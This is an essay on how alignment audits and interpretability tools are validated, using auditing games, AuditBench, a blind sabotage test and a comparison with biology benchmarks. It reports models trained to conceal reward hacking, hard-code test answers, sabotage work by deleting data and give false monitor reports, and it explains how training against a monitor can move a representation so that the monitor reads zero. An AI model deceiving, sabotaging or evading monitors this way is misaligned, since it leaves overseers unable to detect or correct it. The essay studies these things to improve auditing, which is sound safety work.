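In an auditing game, one team trains a worrying trait into a model, and other teams try to discover it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. They planted the objective partly with documents describing the behaviour. Three of the four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

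Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described repeating it with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the developers had used this game to improve the agents.

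Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. But the search could also find texts that had helped to plant the objective. A goal that emerged by accident might leave no such texts, so finding it would depend more on the interpretability tools.

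### Secrets that models are trained to keep

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used a simpler game, training a "Taboo" model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They could recover it both by questioning the model and by reading its activations.

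Later that year, the same researchers and others made a broader comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which added two more kinds of secret. One model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but refused to reveal it. Another gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from one exchange and one tool's output.

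One of these tools was the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, the conversion of a vector into probabilities for the next token, and applies it to an earlier layer. Another was a sparse autoencoder. To choose which latents to show the guesser, the team ranked them by

average strength × log(1 / share of tokens on which the latent is active).

With natural logarithms, a latent with strength 2 active on 10% of tokens scores 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. A latent with strength 1 active on one token in 10,000 scores 9.2, so the ranking favours rare, specific latents.

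On ordinary questions, both tools improved the guesses in most settings. As a null control, the team extracted the same information from the original models, before fine-tuning. This information did not improve the guesses, except with one original model that could already partly decode the hidden instruction. The useful signal therefore came mainly from the planted secret rather than the conversation.

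The tools did less well when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The most successful approach was black-box, using only the model's input and output. The auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method and a similar one, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and the encoded instruction. Reading activations also helped with these two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret when it refuses. For the Taboo model, every method was largely ineffective on direct questions, though combining the written opening with a request for the word in another language worked better.

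### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A handful of secrets is too small a sample to support conclusions about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from synthetic documents that described it. The team then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

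An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
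| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Without an additional language model to generate varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, which fits the weak results of sparse autoencoders against simpler baselines. On average, the five tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. These tools lowered success by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

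In one exception, the model was sceptical about proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed latents related to AI governance, but in 15 of 16 with two of the black-box tools.

A poor result can also come from the agent's mistakes. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder returned a latent about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hard-coding. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it, and a more capable agent might do better with the same latents.

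### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Even a clear success on a planted variable may not carry over to natural ones, because planting can leave marks of its own. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts about baking and some that had learned to give risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model and through the version from before the fine-tuning, and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

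δ = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before).

The web texts were unrelated to the planted topic, yet δ often revealed it. When the team converted δ into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An agent with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only send up to 50 prompts to both versions.

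Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of each activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

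Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Even one unrelated text for every ten about the planted topic reduced it greatly, although one small model then learned the false facts less well. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace. A method that works on a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting something that ordinary training doesn't produce. In an earlier draft of their work on secrets, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo model without unrelated chat data, which made reading its activations unrealistically effective. The final version used ten unrelated examples for each one that taught the secret.

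Varying the training partly answers this objection. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or changed activations helped on some document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same training against confession, perhaps partly because the conversation training included an equal number of ordinary conversations. With only one kind of training, the researchers could have reached a misleading conclusion about the tools. But all four versions came from deliberate training on one behaviour, and a goal that arises over a long and varied training process could be spread more widely through the activations.

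### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid artefacts from planting by studying behaviours that occur naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma 3 27B said that a short program produces random numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the system renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

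The team turned such experiments into prediction tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. Some versions of the predictor could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. All three tools had helped auditors of fine-tuned models, but here none improved on reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after automated attempts to improve how the predictor used the tools.

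The tools sometimes provided useful information, but at other times they missed the cause or were misleading. Their output usually described both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

This is a strong reason not to assume that results on planted behaviours will transfer. However, the experiment changed the task as well as the origin of the behaviour. In the examples about bottled water and AI regulation, the agent got an idea from the tools and then checked it by questioning the model. In this experiment, the predictor was given the idea and could not question the model, because that would have revealed the answer. The behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding errors and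 unusual choices in stories. The tools could still help an investigator decide where to look.

### Clean models and false alarms

Auditors in these games usually know there is something to find. In the experiments on secrets, the guesser even knew what kind of secret it was, such as the user's gender. In *AuditBench*, the agent could make nine wrong accusations without penalty as long as the tenth was right. These rules are reasonable for comparing tools, but the results do not show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

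In *AuditBench*, steering a model's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A list of latents could also produce false leads. The sparse autoencoder tool collected the 50 strongest latents at each token, and even after filtering for coherence, a list that long could easily contain a few that sound suspicious.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audits on five versions of a Claude model. They trained three versions to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and used two harmless versions as controls. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening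 by guessing. The auditor assigned a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each harmless model.

The human review was essential because the automated agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Clear evidence in individual conversations was lost among thousands of others. The harmless models also aroused some suspicion. One had given a plainly false report while acting as a monitor, and auditors would have followed this up in a real audit.

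Two models without hidden goals are too few to estimate an audit's false alarm rate. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all such models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time. The false alarm rate matters a lot if hidden goals are rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that an audit flags 95% of these and 10% of the others. It will flag 19 models with a hidden goal and 98 without one, so only about 16% of its alarms will be correct.

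The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and the auditor relied on their behaviour, so the test doesn't validate any method that reads activations. The closest control for those methods is Cywiński and colleagues' comparison with untuned models, but the guesser in that comparison had to name a secret every time and couldn't answer that there was none.

### Internal features in safety reports

Anthropic often uses interpretability tools in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Its work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5 has also influenced researchers elsewhere. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites it as a case that helped shape the speaker's approach to interpretability research.

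In a blog post on their prediction experiment, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their results imply for system cards, quoting one recent claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This claim about the model's beliefs is reassuring only if it also means that the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought this illegitimate. That is a causal claim and ideally needs a causal test, though it is often hard to design one that isolates the supposed cause. Auditors also often read a model's internal representations after it has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

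Karvonen and colleagues also note that most case studies in system cards do not report what an investigator could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without this comparison, readers generally can't tell how much the tools added. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence only. They still consider the tools valuable, partly because a tool can sometimes put a suspected concept, such as concealment, into words without being given that concept in advance. System cards also tend to examine more sophisticated behaviours than the prediction experiment did, and those behaviours may have clearer internal representations.

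Anthropic's behavioural audits have somewhat better support. The company has cited them in a sabotage risk report as evidence that its current models are unlikely to undermine its work. The blind test with three saboteurs checked a lighter version of the same procedure. That test supports a conclusion about open sabotage, but not about a model that hides its aims.

Anthropic nevertheless expects to rely more on internal evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing focus on fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents. One reason is that newer models do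 more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This trend could make activation-reading tools more useful, because it makes reading the transcript a weaker alternative, but it does not make the tools more accurate. Lindsey writes that the trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitoring techniques.

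## Where the comparison with cell biology holds and where it fails

The eight cases differ mainly in where the right answers came from, and this limits what each test can support.

| Case | Source of ground truth | Known exactly | Null control | Claim the test can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering cells | Earlier studies of the same cells, and simulations | Positions of simulated cells | None without a trajectory | A method can recover an order that exists |
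| Simulated cells and lineage tracing | A written model, or DNA barcodes | The simulated process, or which cells are related | Cells all at one stage | Where a method's assumptions fail |
| Contrast pairs | Benchmark answers | Answers to settled questions, and any distraction added | Probes with random weights | A probe finds truth when truth stands out most |
| Autoencoders on simulated activations | Features that researchers chose | Every feature's direction, strength and timing | Random weights, shuffled directions | Good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features |
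| Autoencoders on real models | Substitute scores | Labels for the scoring tasks | Frozen, shuffled or random parts, and untrained models | A dictionary beats an arbitrary one on that score |
| Networks with known states | Bayes' rule, or the rules of a game | The ideal state for each input | Untrained networks, shuffled states | A network encodes the state and, after a causal test, uses it |
| Curves in activations | Dates, counts and other values | The value for each text | Random directions or shuffled values, in some studies | Activations follow the value in order |
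| Planted variables | The researchers' own training | What they trained the model to do | Original or harmless models | An auditor can find secrets of that kind, planted in that way |

Researchers have exact answers mostly for things they built themselves. The naturally occurring variables with exact answers are simple, such as a character count or which cells share an ancestor.

### Findings common to both fields

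In both fields, the ranking of methods depends on the data and the score, so no method is always best. Methods tend to follow whatever varies most, which makes the first principal component a surprisingly good baseline both for tracking cell development and for telling true statements from false ones. A method can fit the data well with the wrong structure. It can also give the same wrong result on every run, and methods that share assumptions can make the same mistake. Many methods return an answer even when there is nothing to find. A variable that researchers can read from a cell or a network may have no effect on what the cell or network does next.

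Methods in both fields also usually need outside information to determine the direction of an answer. *Inferring Developmental Chronologies from Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Data*, Cannoodt's manual for the ordering method SCORPIUS, includes a function for reversing a finished trajectory, because the method does not determine which end comes first. Contrast-consistent search also leaves the direction undetermined, because reversing a probe's outputs does not change its loss.

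### Running the same input twice

Sequencing normally destroys a cell, so biologists who disable a gene have to compare the altered cells with different, unaltered ones, which gives them an average effect. If the average change in pseudotime is zero, the gene may have no influence, or disabling it may push half of the cells forward and the other half back. An interpretability researcher can run one input twice, change a single activation the second time, and see the effect on that input. Techniques that draw RNA from a living cell let biologists measure the same cell before and after a change, but nobody can return the cell to its earlier state and run it again without the change.

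Activations also have essentially no measurement error, whereas sequencing captures only some of a cell's RNA. A method for ordering cells may fail because the counts are too noisy. Noise does not plausibly explain why a label-free method fails on activations if a probe trained on labels can easily recover the variable from them.

These advantages help much more with checking a variable than with finding one, because a causal test can only check a variable that someone has already proposed. The test can also mislead by creating activations that the model would never produce on its own, as some interchange interventions do. Biologists have a similar problem, because a cell that lacks a gene may compensate in ways that a normal cell does not.

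### No list to sample from

Cell biologists usually know roughly what they are looking for. They choose a tissue because immature cells there develop into known types, and they know some of the genes that are active in the immature and the mature cells. The details can still surprise them, as the inherited bias in blood progenitors did. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model doesn't know how many variables there are or what most of them represent.

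This changes what a benchmark's average score means. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) recommend choosing datasets that represent the domain of interest, ideally with standard sampling methods. Biologists could approximate this by listing tissues and processes and drawing some at random, but there is no list of a language model's variables to draw from.

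The 113 datasets in sae-probes and the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* are variables that somebody thought of. People probably think first of variables that are easy to name, and these may also be easier to find. A method that found 90% of the variables in these benchmarks would not necessarily find 90% of everything the model represents.

### Is there a lineage tracing for language models?

Lineage tracing gives biologists an outside reference for natural variables, because a cell's family record does not depend on its gene activity. Language models have equivalents for some variables. Researchers can calculate variables that describe the text, such as a date or the length of a line. For variables that describe what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request, they can run the model from the same point as many times as they like. These repeated runs have an advantage over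 lineage tracing because copies of a model are identical, while sister cells are only similar.

For the causes of natural behaviour, the closest equivalent is probably an experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who edited real users' prompts and measured how often a behaviour occurred before and after each edit. They did not use activations, so their results can serve as a gold standard for tools that do. However, the results identify only the part of a prompt that matters, not the internal variable that carries the effect.

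Beliefs and goals are much harder to validate. A blood progenitor eventually becomes some kind of blood cell, and biologists can wait to see which. But a hidden goal might affect behaviour only in situations that never arise during testing, and a model could represent a statement as false and still assert it. Since no later event is sure to reveal the answer, researchers plant known variables in the model instead.

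Biologists also plant known answers to test their methods. In *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019) describe adding synthetic RNA at known relative concentrations and mixing different cell lines. They warn that the added material may not vary as much as natural material, and that results for cell lines may not apply to more diverse populations. The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a language model are a similar problem.

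They also describe semi-simulated data, which researchers make by adding an artificial signal to real measurements, preserving the natural variation and correlations. An interpretability researcher could similarly add a direction of known strength to real activations and check whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the result finds it. But the added direction would have no role in the model's own computation, so finding it would be only weak evidence that the autoencoder can find variables the model uses.

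### Training against a monitor

If developers train a language model in a way that rewards it for passing a monitor, its activations can come to depend on that monitor, whereas a cell's gene activity does not depend on which program a biologist later uses to analyse it.

Suppose that *w* and *u* are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a model stores the variable *y* as

*h* = *y*(0.8*w* + 0.6*u*).

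A monitor that reads the direction *w* gets 0.8*y*. Suppose developers add a penalty on the square of this reading. Training could remove the variable, which is presumably what they want. It could also change the activation to *h* = *yu* and adjust the later layers to read *u*. The monitor would then read zero while the model behaves exactly as before. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it does not favor removing the variable over moving it.

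Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. If they train several versions of a model and release the one that causes the fewest alarms, they favour low readings, whatever the reason. Even training that penalises only a model's outputs may affect monitors, since tools that read or changed activations stopped helping in *AuditBench* after the stricter training against confession. Trajectory benchmarks have no similar problem, but results for a monitor may stop applying once developers have used it in training, and they would have to test it again on the new model.

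### Who runs the test

Most of the tests above were designed by people with a stake in the result. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self‐assessment trap*, point out that journals often require developers to compare a new method with existing ones, which makes the developers "judge, jury and executioner". In 57 papers whose authors assessed their own methods, they found none that presented a method as good but not the best. Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two scores. When papers used more than two scores, most methods did not come first on all of them.

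Boulesteix and colleagues found a similar pattern in 55 papers on classification methods from 2010 to 2012. None of the 43 papers that introduced a method reported that it did worse than existing ones. Of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods, five found no clear winner.

These surveys do not show how much of the claimed improvement was real, since new methods should be better. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) therefore checked how pairs of programs for preparing DNA methylation data fared in later comparisons by people who had developed neither program. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced it, but only 64% in the later ones. The newer methods did tend to be better, but much less reliably than their developers reported.

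The exact size of this gap is uncertain. The study covers one narrow class of programs, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a method and expected those papers to report overly favorable results. Boulesteix co-wrote both this study and the guidelines by Weber and colleagues, so the case for neutral comparisons comes partly from one group of researchers.

One way around the bias is to ignore each developer's own method and compare only the others. Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks on programs that align short pieces of DNA. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and one called Bowtie second, so the blogger concluded that Bowtie was best. Boulesteix and colleagues considered this approach but warn that developers usually spend less effort on the competing methods, so even the comparisons between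 those may be poor.

Weber and colleagues suggest two ways to treat methods equally. The people running a benchmark can be about equally familiar with every method, or they can involve the original developers and report which ones declined to take part. They should also put similar effort into tuning each method, and can use blinding to avoid favouring any. Using identical settings for every method is not always fair, because different methods may need different settings.

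Community challenges separate assessors from developers more clearly. In the DREAM challenges in systems biology, the organisers fix the assessment and developers submit their methods. Auditing games divide the roles in much the same way. However, in the blind test of sabotage audits, Anthropic both supplied the models and tested its own procedure. Blinding the auditor keeps the answer from leaking, but the organisers can still choose a task that suits their method.

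### Two benchmarks with interested authors

The benchmark of 45 methods for ordering cells was not fully neutral. Its developers included Robrecht Cannoodt, who wrote SCORPIUS, one of the methods tested, and Wouter Saelens, who contributed to it. The team's blog post, *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*, gives their experience of developing a method as one reason for the project. SCORPIUS joined the leading group only in the final version of the benchmark, after the team had changed most of its accuracy scores.

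This does not show favouritism, because much else had also changed, and Slingshot, developed by other researchers, was a leader both times. The team checked its scores against written rules, published its code and data, and asked every method's developers for feedback. About a third replied, and the team improved how it ran their methods. Most methods therefore lacked the help from their developers that SCORPIUS had automatically. Readers can leave SCORPIUS out of the published results to compare the remaining methods more neutrally, although the choice of scores could still favour methods that resemble it.

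Chanin helped to create SAEBench, which makes the negative findings of his audit of it more credible. But he also co-created SynthSAEBench, the simulator that supplied the true features for the audit. If that simulator is unrealistic, a score could fail the audit and still be useful on language models.

The audit has several safeguards against this. Its code and trained autoencoders are public. It includes control tasks and repeats some tests with altered versions of the simulator. Part of its evidence against TPP and SCR comes from a real model. Chanin acknowledges that the audit used only three random sets of simulated tasks and that most of its other tests used a single language model.

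Outsiders can also repeat the simulations without much computing time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, a review of benchmarking in computational biology, treats evaluating the benchmark itself as part of benchmarking. Ideally, someone unconnected to SAEBench or SynthSAEBench would repeat the audit with their own simulator.

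### How many planted variables are enough?

Even a perfectly neutral test supports some claims much more easily than others. One well-tested example is enough to show that a variable is present, even though the method may have missed many others. False alarms can undermine such a claim, especially when researchers examine many candidates. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a search through 500 candidates, none of them real, would produce about five spurious discoveries.

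A claim about order can also rest on a single variable. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so a method has a one in 360 chance of finding the right order by luck. For seven stages along a line, ignoring direction, the chance is one in 2,520. Luck is therefore easy to rule out, but the method may have found a different variable with the same order, such as position in a text that describes a week from Monday to Sunday. To tell the two variables apart, researchers need examples in which they differ. Finding more variables would not help.

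A claim of absence, such as "this model has no hidden goal", depends on how often the method misses what is there. Suppose that researchers plant 30 variables and a method finds all of them. If its true miss rate is *m* and the results are independent, the probability of this perfect record is (1 − *m*)³⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

Even if the method succeeds 30 times out of 30, its miss rate could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence. One failure among the 30 would raise this upper limit to about 15%. To lower it to 1%, the method would need to succeed 299 times out of 299.

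The results may not be independent, either. The 56 models in *AuditBench*, for example, share only 14 behaviours, with four models for each. For a tool that found the behaviour in all 56, the limit would be about 5% if every model counted as a separate test. If the tool would always either succeed on all four models with the same behaviour or fail on all four, there would effectively be only 14 tests, and the limit would be 19%.

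The calculation also assumes that natural variables are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose the method misses 10% of planted variables, but only half of the natural variables are as easy to find and it never finds the other half. It then misses 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55% of natural variables. Planting more variables of the same kind would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not reveal the other half.

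A clean result can still be useful. If 20 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal and an audit misses 10% of them, two will pass. If the audit also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models, 882 of those will pass. The share of models with a hidden goal falls from 2% before the audit to about 0.2% among those that pass. If the audit instead misses 55% of the models with a hidden goal, the share falls only to about 1.2%.
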